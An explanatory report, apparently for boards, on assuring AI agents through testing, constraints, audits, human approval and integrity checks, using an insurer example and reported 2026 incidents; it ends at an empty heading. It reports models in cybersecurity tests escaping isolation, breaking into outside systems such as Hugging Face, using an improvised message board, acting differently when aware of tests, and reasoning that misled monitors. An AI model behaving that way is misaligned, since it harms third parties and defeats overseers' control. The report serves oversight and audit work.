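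XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has not published the evidence that would help to decide. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic's audit linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Boards need that estimate most, and a developer could start to produce it by comparing matched cases in which the model did and did not suspect a test.

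### Evidence that adds to a clean record

Few engineers would rely on the 3/*n* limit alone, because it ignores everything they know about a system apart from the test count. Suppose the insurer's engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that the agent cannot break the approval rule, and think that if they are wrong, it will do so on 0.1% of claims. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that they are wrong falls from 10% to just over 0.5%. If the flaw would instead show up only once in 100,000 claims, the same tests would reduce that probability only to 9.7%. Tests are very good at ruling out common faults, but confidence that there are no rare ones has to come from other evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini found.

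Developers use prior knowledge in this way. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their goals. It also lists, as one limit of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Such judgements can change quickly. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

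A company can also release a system in stages, so that the risk it takes at each stage is never much more than the evidence supports. If the insurer gives the agent 3,000 real claims, checks every payment and finds no breach, it can give the agent 6,000 next. At the upper limit of 3/3,000, there would be about six breaches in that second stage. The same holds at every later doubling if each stage is clean, and after seven doublings the agent would be handling nearly a full year's claims in one stage. Anthropic stages access by user instead. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that everyone can use with strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for the version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Staging helps much less where a single failure would be intolerable, or where attackers wait until the system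 is worth attacking.

Monitoring the agent in use tests it on every real claim, under the conditions that matter. If the insurer matched payments with approvals every night, and the agent was breaking the rule 400 times a year, staff would have about a 95% chance of finding a breach within three days. They could then stop the agent after a handful of bad payments, although they might not get the money back. This check is simple and does not depend on anything the model writes. Checks that rely on interpreting a model's actions or its written reasoning are less certain. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the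 institute had anticipated.

More realistic tests would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. An insurer has an advantage here because it can replay real past claims through a copy of its own payment software. For more dangerous abilities, making a test realistic conflicts with keeping the model contained. UK AISI allowed internet access in the exercise that went wrong, which was then its standard practice for such tests, but it has since stopped doing so. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

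The remaining option is evidence of why a breach cannot happen, which comes from examining the mechanism that prevents it. If the insurer's payment software blocks any payment above $5,000 without an approval code that the agent cannot create, an engineer can read the few lines of code that enforce this limit and check that every payment passes through them. It then hardly matters whether the agent can tell it is being tested, because the software blocks the payment either way. Tests are still necessary, since the code may contain a mistake or a payment may have another route out. But they now cover a short program that does the same thing every time, so 3,000 clean results, backed by the engineer's reading of the code, justify far more confidence than 3,000 clean results from the model alone.

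## Constraints on an AI system and evidence that they are enforced

The insurer could hold its agent to the rule against unapproved payments above $5,000 in several ways. It could use payment software that blocks them, put the rule in a company policy, choose a model that its developer has trained to respect such limits, or write the rule into the agent's instructions. Each is a constraint, meaning a rule that limits what an AI system may do. They differ in what would happen if the agent tried to pay $9,000 without approval.

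### What holds a constraint in place

A written policy binds people, but it doesn't affect an AI system until someone trains, instructs or configures the system to match. Similarly, the risk thresholds in frontier developers' safety frameworks govern the decision to release a model but don't restrain the model once it is running. Meta's framework, for example, has a threshold of "moderate or lower risk". Meta reported that its model Muse Spark Contemplating fell within that threshold when deployed in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. It based this judgement on safeguards carried over from the earlier Muse Spark and on a targeted subset of the tests it had used for that model. The usefulness of such a threshold depends on who judges the risk and whether that person can stop a launch.

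A developer can also train a constraint into the model. Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution, and it published a new version for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. Most of it explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it also sets a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases, such as a ban on helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties. The model learns even these rules only through training, which makes a breach less likely but cannot rule one out.

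Anthropic has some evidence of how far training can fall short. After its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, it built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. The improvement is large, but a payment limit that was breached 30% of the time would be useless. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% is, partly because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

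Instructions given at run time are the easiest constraint to add, and they can have a large effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model would attack the computers around it during a difficult cybersecurity exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model. But the effect varies between models. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its targets were real made little difference until that evidence was unambiguous. A company that changes models therefore cannot assume that an instruction will work as well as before.

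The wording of a constraint also matters. Anthropic's prompts in those tests falsely stated that the models had no internet access and set no other limit on where they could search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment.

The surrounding software can enforce a constraint whatever the model outputs. Permissions determine which systems an agent's account can use, caps limit the size or number of its actions, and isolation removes its connection to other systems. The insurer's payment block is one such constraint.

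Policies, trained rules and instructions depend on compliance, whereas a software limit is meant to make breaking the rule impossible. A director can usually find out which kind the company has by asking what would happen if the agent tried to break the rule. An answer such as "the bank transfer would fail" describes a software limit, which an engineer can demonstrate, while "it has been told not to" means the company is relying on the agent to comply.

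Software limits work only for rules that a program can evaluate, so nobody can write one that blocks every unkind or misleading sentence. They also have to block every route to a forbidden action. An agent that cannot approve its own payments may still be able to edit the list of approvers, and capable models are good at finding such gaps. Companies therefore also need to train rules into the model and give it instructions, to cover conduct that software cannot judge and cases where a software limit fails.

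### Rules that someone can check

A checkable rule has a named owner who can change the system, a definition of breach that two people would apply the same way, and a recorded event that triggers the check. The insurer's payment rule can meet all three conditions, but "never mislead a customer" meets none as written.

| | No payment above $5,000 without approval | Never mislead a customer |
|---|---|---|
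| Owner | The head of claims, who controls the payment software | Unclear, since claims, legal and marketing staff all shape what customers read |
| Breach | A payment above $5,000 with no earlier approval from an authorised person | Disputed, since an incomplete answer may mislead one customer and satisfy another |
| Recorded trigger | The payment system logs every amount | None, so someone must read the conversation or wait for a complaint |

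The payment rule still needs careful drafting. If the limit applies to each payment, the agent could settle a $12,000 claim in three payments of $4,000 without approval. If approval can come after payment, staff could approve a month's payments in one afternoon. The insurer might define a breach in terms that a programmer can turn into a test: any payment that takes the total paid on a claim above $5,000 before an authorised person has approved that total.

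The insurer can't drop the rule against misleading customers just because it is hard to check, and the law may well require it. But it can derive narrower rules that are easier to check, such as that the agent must give a reason for every refusal, quote the policy clause it relies on and tell the customer how to appeal. These rules will miss some deception, because an agent can quote the correct clause and still leave a customer with a false impression. To look for the rest, two adjusters could grade the same sample of conversations each month against a written guide and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the conversations, a reported breach rate of 1% means very little.

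### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness separately. Design effectiveness means that the control would prevent or detect a breach in time if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness means that it worked as described throughout the period under review, and that the people running it had the authority and skill they needed.

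If the insurer's payment block covers bank transfers but not cheques, its design is faulty, even if it has a perfect record of blocking transfers. A block that covers every kind of payment is soundly designed, but if staff turned it off for nine days after a storm to clear a backlog, it did not operate effectively that year. A policy document and a demonstration on the day of the audit would not reveal that gap.

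Six leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, an internal team at each company should check that controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended and that the company fixes the faults it finds. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

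The amount of testing a control needs depends on what carries it out. A conventional program treats the same input the same way each time, so an auditor can test each path through it a few times and then concentrate on whether anyone changed it during the year. A person may be less careful on some days than others, so the auditor needs examples from the whole year. A control that relies on an AI model's judgement, such as a second model that reviews the agent's letters, needs at least as many examples as one carried out by a person, because the model can give different answers to the same input and a small change in wording can alter its answer.

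### How an auditor tests a control

An auditor usually starts with a walk-through, following a single case from start to finish. At the insurer, this might be a $9,000 claim for a damaged roof. The auditor watches the agent propose the payment, sits with the person who approves it and traces the money to the customer's bank. Each person explains what they do and what they would do if something looked wrong. One case can't show how often the control fails, but a walk-through often reveals payment routes missing from the official diagram, such as a shared password or a form for urgent payments.

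Once the design looks sound, the auditor independently repeats some of the control's work, which is called re-performance. For the approval step, an experienced adjuster could take claims that the insurer's approvers had already approved and decide them again, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the approver's decision. Comparing the two sets of decisions gives better evidence of how well the approvers review claims than their signatures do.

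Sampling extends these checks over the whole period. Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the year's 32,000 large payments at random and finds a valid approval for every one. By the zero-failure formula, the breach rate could still be as high as 4.9%, or about 1,560 unapproved payments. If one of the 60 had lacked an approval, the upper limit would be 7.7%, or nearly 2,500 payments. A sample of this size suits a control whose occasional failure does little harm, but it is too small for a rule that the board expects to hold every time.

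The auditor must also draw the sample from the payments, ideally from the bank's list. An auditor who starts with 60 approval forms and finds the matching payments will miss any payment that has no form.

Here the insurer does not need to sample, because a database query can match all 32,000 payments with their approvals. If the logs are complete, the query shows whether any payment went out unapproved, but not whether the approvers did their job. The auditor should therefore use the time saved for re-performance.

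Sampling is an especially weak way to catch rare, serious breaches. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six test runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample of all the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

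An auditor can use planted test cases to see how a control responds to a breach, since a sample of real activity may not contain one. With the insurer's permission, the auditor could have the agent's account request a $9,000 payment with no approval, then record whether the software blocked it, whether an alarm went off and how soon anyone reacted. Anthropic ran a similar test of its monitors, using its own past incidents. It reports that its new live monitors, which block actions before they happen, catch the behaviour reliably. The auto mode filter in Claude Code, its programming product, would have blocked two of the three incidents disclosed in July. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. Testing against past incidents cannot show how the monitors would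 handle a new kind of failure, but it did reveal a weakness that a description of the monitors would not have revealed.

The auditor then reviews exceptions and overrides, because nearly every control has a legitimate way around it. The insurer should be able to list every time someone lifted the payment block, with the person's name, the reason and when the block was restored. A long list suggests that the limit does not suit the work. An empty list may mean that staff always kept to the limit, or that they share an approver's password and never need a formal override.

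Finally, the auditor checks that earlier faults have been fixed and tests the repairs with new cases. An incident at OpenAI in July shows why new cases matter. After models under test had taken over an internal software service, responders removed the models' access, blocked the known routes and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the models had found another route to the internet through the same service.

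### Human approval as a control

The insurer's arrangement depends on a person approving large payments. Software can confirm that an authorised person clicked "approve", but not that the person read the claim. With 250 working days a year, 32,000 large payments come to 128 a day. A single approver working eight hours without a break would have less than four minutes to review each claim, including its photographs and repair estimate. Most of the agent's proposals will be correct, so an approver who approves them all without reading them will seldom see a bad result.

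A high approval rate can result from an excellent agent or an inattentive approver. To tell which, the insurer needs to know how many proposals should have been refused. If careful re-examination suggested that 200 of the 32,000 should have been, and the approvers refused only 20, they caught at most 10% of the bad proposals. But 200 is only 0.6% of 32,000, so a sample of 500 claims would contain about three bad proposals, too few for a reliable estimate.

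Planting flawed claims is cheaper. Suppose the insurer adds 30 of them to the approvers' queue over several months, with a safeguard that prevents any payment. If the approvers stop 24, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The estimate is rough, but it measures attention directly. Staff may resent the exercise as a trap, so managers should tell them that it happens but not when, and use the results to adjust workloads before blaming anyone.

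Approval logs normally record only the decision, which makes it hard to measure how often people approve without checking. Frontier developers have, however, reported cases in which their own reviewers let warnings pass. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person reviewed each flag. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

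A review can also fail when the reviewers investigate before giving approval. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to models in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report. They had found the source of the alert, but they could not judge from that how serious it was.

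An insurer can make approval more meaningful by asking approvers to enter their own estimate before they see the agent's figure. It could also raise the limit above which claims need approval, so that approvers have fewer claims to review and more time for each. If the limit stays low, it looks prudent, but approvers are too busy to review claims properly. Raising it would put more money at risk without a person's review, so the board should decide deliberately whether to accept that risk.

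### Test environments that were not sealed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had gained access to other organisations' systems. The companies had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do and relied on isolation from the internet to keep the tests safe, but the isolation failed in every case.

| Incident | Limit that failed | Who noticed | How late |
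|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Internet isolation at a testing partner, left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | The same isolation | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation | About seven months |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation in OpenAI's own test environment, which models broke through | Hugging Face on its own systems, then OpenAI | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, and about eight weeks after its first warning signs |
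| Meta | Internet isolation at the same testing partner | Not public in August | Not public in August |

The partner was Irregular, which works for several developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about it until a review that Anthropic began on 23 July. Anthropic found the three incidents within two days and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

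The control failed more in operation than in design. A sealed environment would have been a reasonable control, but this one was not sealed, and trying to open an outside web page before each test would probably have revealed that. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.

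OpenAI reported a separate incident at Irregular with the same cause, in which a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during such tests. Three developers had in effect relied on the same faulty control, so a board would have been wrong to take comfort from its competitors using the same tester.

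The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was more serious. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the isolation depended on the security of an internal service through which models could install software. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service that let them reach the internet. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, and it used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests.

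OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June followed, as did an outage of the internal service on 4 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Between 11 and 13 July, models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was behind the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on 20 July it linked its models to the break-in.

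The people who saw the early signs apparently had no clear rule for when to escalate them. OpenAI has since said it is clarifying when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the alert is recorded and the deadline is fixed, an auditor can check from the logs whether staff followed this rule.

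OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing how this incident had happened, so the claim is better evidence that the company has closed this gap than that the monitoring would detect the next incident.

Less is known about Meta's case. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that its model exploited a security weakness in a third party's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. Press reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had published an evaluation of that model against its framework's thresholds and explained how it decided to deploy it, but a deployment decision does not secure a contractor's test environment. WUWM (2026)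 reported that Meta would not give further details of what the model did. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 7 August to ask when and how the company first detected the activity. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta planned to release more information after its review.

Boards should treat a company's first account of an incident as provisional. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not disclose the late May sighting until August. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). By September it had found the fourth incident and concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and acted recklessly. It said it should not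 have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. Both companies deserve credit for publishing the corrections. They had issued the first accounts quickly so that others could respond, and a board should ask for the same speed and a date for the fuller report.

### Records that can explain one decision

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct these events because they had kept detailed transcripts. A company that uses AI agents may have many records and still be unable to explain a particular action. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, June 2026) is a benchmark for judging whether an agent's records are good enough to answer questions about a single decision.

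The benchmark covers eight kinds of question. An investigator needs to know who acted, on whose authority, what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, which rule applied, and what evidence the decision was based on. The remaining questions concern the data and accounts the agent touched, the versions of the model and instructions in use, and how far anyone can verify the record itself.

Solozobov took eight types of record and generated each in eight conditions, which gave 64 artificial cases. One condition was complete. In the other seven, a program removed evidence or introduced contradictions, for example by deleting the approval or giving two different names for the person who acted. Only the eight complete cases could answer every question. Solozobov then applied several checks that a company might use to decide that its records are adequate:

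| Check | Cases passed | Cases wrongly passed | Wrongly passed, as a share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace (a log of the agent's steps) exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| The record follows a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger (a signed or tamper-evident record) exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a validator made for its type | 8 | 0 | 0% |
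| Solozobov's own scorer, which examines each question | 8 | 0 | 0% |

A check that tested only whether a log existed passed 56 cases, 48 of them wrongly. All three simple checks passed every record that was missing the approval or the applicable rule.

The percentages don't measure how often real companies have such gaps. Solozobov, an independent researcher working alone, built the cases by damaging complete records, so a check that looks only for a surviving log was bound to fail. The benchmark also doesn't show that a detailed scorer is necessary, because two simpler checks made the same pass or fail decisions as Solozobov's detailed one. His scorer judged the individual questions correctly only 56% of the time, and did worst, at 25%, on questions about what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. Solozobov acknowledges these limits and does not present the benchmark as a test of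 legal compliance.

The eight questions are more useful to a board than the scores. The insurer could pick one $9,000 payment at random and ask staff who had no part in it to answer the questions using only the records. With a log of the amount, the time and the approver's name, they could answer some of the questions, but the log would not show which version of the agent's instructions was in force that day or whether the approver had opened the repair estimate.

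## Integrity of the system and of its records

To explain one $9,000 payment, the insurer needs to know which instructions the agent had that day, and it needs a payment record that nobody has edited since. These needs depend on the integrity of the system and of its records. System integrity means that the running system is the one the company tested and approved, and record integrity means that the records of what the system did are complete and unaltered. A board relies on system integrity when it applies a test result to the live system, and on record integrity when it reads a report compiled from logs.

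Computer specialists usually treat integrity as one aim of security, alongside keeping data confidential and systems available, but a company can lose one without the other. A thief who copies the insurer's customer files breaches its security without altering anything. An employee who is authorized to edit the agent's instructions but skips the approval step breaks system integrity without any intruder. Integrity also differs from accuracy. The employee's edit might raise the agent's agreement with adjusters from 97% to 98%, making the system more accurate, but the insurer would then have no current evidence that it follows the approval rule. Integrity here doesn't mean a person's honesty either, since honest staff can install the wrong version of a program by mistake.

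### What makes up the system

The model is only one part of the claims agent, and a change to any other part can also invalidate evidence that the insurer has already paid for.

| Part | Example of a change | Earlier evidence it can void |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one | Every test of the agent's behaviour, including the 3,000 clean claims |
| Instructions | A manager adds "settle storm claims the same day" | Tests of when the agent refers a claim to a person |
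| Tools | The agent gains the ability to issue cheques | The engineer's finding that every payment passes through the block |
| Permissions | The agent's account can now edit the list of approvers | The finding that the agent cannot approve its own payments |
| Data sources | The agent starts reading repair estimates from an outside website | Results of attacks by the red team, since a fraudster could plant text on the site |
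| Filters | Staff loosen the screening of claimants' messages | The same red-team results |

A change to the system rarely invalidates all the evidence about it. If the supplier replaces the model, the engineer's reading of the payment block's code still holds, because that code works the same way whatever the model outputs. The engineer only has to consider whether a more capable model could get around the block. The insurer can avoid much retesting by recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on.

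Some agents also keep notes from one task and read them during the next. These notes work like instructions that nobody approved, so the insurer should either clear them regularly or review them as it reviews instructions.

### Change control

Change control is the procedure that keeps the running system the same as the approved one. If the manager in the table wants to add the sentence about storm claims, the manager files a request with a reason. An engineer lists the evidence that depends on the instructions, and testers rerun the tests that produced it, in this case the large test claims. Someone who did not write the sentence approves the exact text. Software then installs that text, keeps the old version in case the insurer needs to restore it, and records who did what and when.

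Even a one-sentence edit needs this much work, because the sentence could lead the agent to pay first and seek approval afterwards. Staff will be tempted to treat an edit in plain English as too small to count. Some changes, however, can't wait for a full review. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions on a Sunday night to curb its flattery, a week of review would have done more harm than good. A workable procedure therefore includes an emergency route, with a review the next day. A director can ask what share of last year's changes took that route, because a high figure suggests that staff are using it to avoid review.

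### When the supplier changes the model

A deployer can follow this procedure perfectly and still end up running a different model. Suppliers commonly let customers request a model by the name of a fixed version or by a general name, which the supplier points to the current version. An insurer that uses the general name agrees in advance to changes it will not see. Requesting a fixed version is safer, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the insurer still has to take the supplier's word for what is running on the supplier's computers.

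The contract can require notice of changes and enough time to retest. The insurer can also run test claims every night to look for changes. If it used a fresh sample of 500 claims each night, a 97% agreement rate would typically vary by about three-quarters of a percentage point through chance. A fall to 94% would stand out on the first night, but a fall to 96% might not. The tests would almost certainly miss a change that affected only one claim in 10,000, so the insurer would still need notice from the supplier.

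A company that downloads a model with public weights holds the file, so it can check that the file has not changed.

### Fingerprints and signed releases

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, makes that check quick. A program uses a fixed procedure to compute a short code from the file's entire contents. One common procedure, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one word or an entire model. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file that matches a given file's SHA-256 fingerprint.

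The insurer takes a fingerprint of each part of the agent at approval and stores the list where the agent's engineers cannot edit it. Every hour, a separate program fingerprints the parts in use and compares the results with the list. The program has to be separate because an intruder who controls a computer can make it report whatever fingerprint the checker expects.

The comparison reveals a change after it has happened, while a signed release can prevent one. The person who approves releases holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the insurer's servers hold a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the fingerprint of the approved version to produce a signature. A server can use the public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that exact version, but not to create a new signature. If the insurer sets its servers to refuse anything without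 a valid signature, an unapproved version will not start.

A digital signature proves only that someone used the private key. That person may have stolen the key, or the key's owner may have signed without reading the record. Requiring signatures from two people reduces both risks. Digital signatures also depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve, so the insurer should be able to switch to a new signature method and sign its old records again.

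### A chained log

Logs need a different technique because they keep growing. In a chained log, each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. A toy version for a log of payments adds each payment to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint.

| Entry | Payment | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
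| 1 | $4,210 | 000 | 4,210 × 37 = 155,770 | 770 |
| 2 | $9,035 | 770 | 9,805 × 37 = 362,785 | 785 |
| 3 | $1,768 | 785 | 2,553 × 37 = 94,461 | 461 |

Suppose nobody approved the $9,035 payment, and an employee hides this by changing the amount in entry 2 to $4,935. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 5,705 × 37 = 211,085, so the fingerprint should be 085, but the log has 785. If the employee changes the fingerprint to 085, it no longer matches the 785 stored in entry 3. If the employee then recalculates entry 3, the log is consistent again, but its final fingerprint has changed from 461 to 561.

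Anyone who kept a copy of 461 can now see that someone rewrote the log, but without an outside copy, the employee's change would go undetected. The insurer should therefore send the latest fingerprint every day to someone who cannot edit the log, such as its external auditor. This short code can reveal changes to any earlier entry without disclosing anything about customers.

The toy recipe is much too weak for real use. If an employee had written $4,035 instead of $4,935, the fingerprint would still have been 785. SHA-256 fixes this weakness, and a real entry would also include the time, the approver and the versions of the model and instructions in use.

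These techniques can prove that the model in use is the one that was approved, but not that it is safe. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed any fingerprint check, because OpenAI had approved that version for release. A fingerprint also cannot reveal a hidden objective that a model acquired in training, so auditors have to search for one by other means.

A chained log also cannot show that every event was logged. If the agent had made a fourth payment through a route that writes no entry, the three entries above would still be consistent. The log would also be consistent if someone deleted the newest entries before the daily fingerprint was sent out. The insurer can find such gaps only by comparing the log with a source it does not control. For payments, it can use the bank's list, but outside records of what the agent read or told a customer are harder to find.

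### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by VentureBeat, someone changed the bot's prompt (its standing instructions) without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. The company reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

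An hourly fingerprint comparison would have flagged this change by about 4:15 a.m., whatever its wording. A signature check could have stopped the servers from loading the new prompt. Either check would have worked only if the person who bypassed the review could not also alter the approved list or use the signing key. xAI did not publish how the person bypassed the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company lacked such checks or had checks that failed.

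An earlier incident shows a limit of fingerprints. In February 2025 Grok's prompt included a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). If one employee's decision was enough to put a prompt into service, the approved list would have contained the new prompt and every fingerprint would have matched. Only a rule requiring a second person's approval would have made the change a breach. Users found the line because xAI let them see the prompt.

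After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes, a round-the-clock monitoring team and public copies of Grok's prompts, which it still keeps on the software site GitHub. But a published prompt is evidence about the system only if it is the one in use. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, could not find that line in the published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into service. A deployer has the same problem with any supplier's document about a model, unless something ties the document to the version in use.

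### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its account on 3 November, and Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the fullest summary of it. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets (its stores of cryptocurrency) downloaded a doctored version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did. Three later steps left traces that integrity checks look for:

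| Date | What the attackers did | Check that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| September | Sent a second engineer a job-interview exercise whose hidden code replaced part of a genuine programming tool on his work computer | Comparing the tool's fingerprint with its publisher's |
| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers | Comparing the AI tool's fingerprint, if they had altered it; otherwise, reviewing its permissions and its log |
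| 29 October | Used a stolen access token to install their own software package and run a malicious script | Refusing any package without a valid signature |

Binance began investigating only after an internal alert about large transfers, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The first wallets had lost 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. A check that caught the takeover of 20 October would have given Binance nine days' warning. The signature check was the last chance to stop the attackers, who held a token that let them install software but would also have needed a signing key. This check helps only if the key is not also on an engineer's laptop.

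The AI tool's role in the Binance hack is easy to overstate. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but in the article's step-by-step account, it helped them reach two engineers' computers, and they used stolen credentials for the rest. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours of the theft, had attributed the breach to one engineer's laptop. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said that Binance's own AI was the only new element and that no other step needed a model.

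Published accounts of the report do not make clear whether the attackers altered the AI tool or used it as it was. A fingerprint check would have detected an altered tool, but an unaltered one would have passed while giving the attackers whatever access it already had. Later statements point towards excessive access. InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, said the theft might be connected with overly broad permissions granted when the company introduced internal AI tools, though Binance had not established the final technical cause. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) also reports that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year and has now invited three outside security firms to audit it.

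If He Yi is right, change control over permissions would have provided the most useful integrity evidence, months before the theft. A reviewer who saw a request to give the AI tool access to wallet engineers' computers could have asked why it needed that access. Companies that review every line of code may still grant an AI tool broad access quickly, because doing so makes the tool more useful and doesn't change the code.

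Records of such attacks may also be incomplete, Segal notes, because an engineer who suspects that an interview exercise was malicious has to admit to job-hunting on a company laptop to report it. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Binance has since run a simulated attack on its own staff. Seven people failed, and each received a serious warning that another failure could lead to dismissal, InternetUA reports. The warnings may make staff more careful but also discourage victims of real attacks from reporting them.

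### A model's account of its own actions

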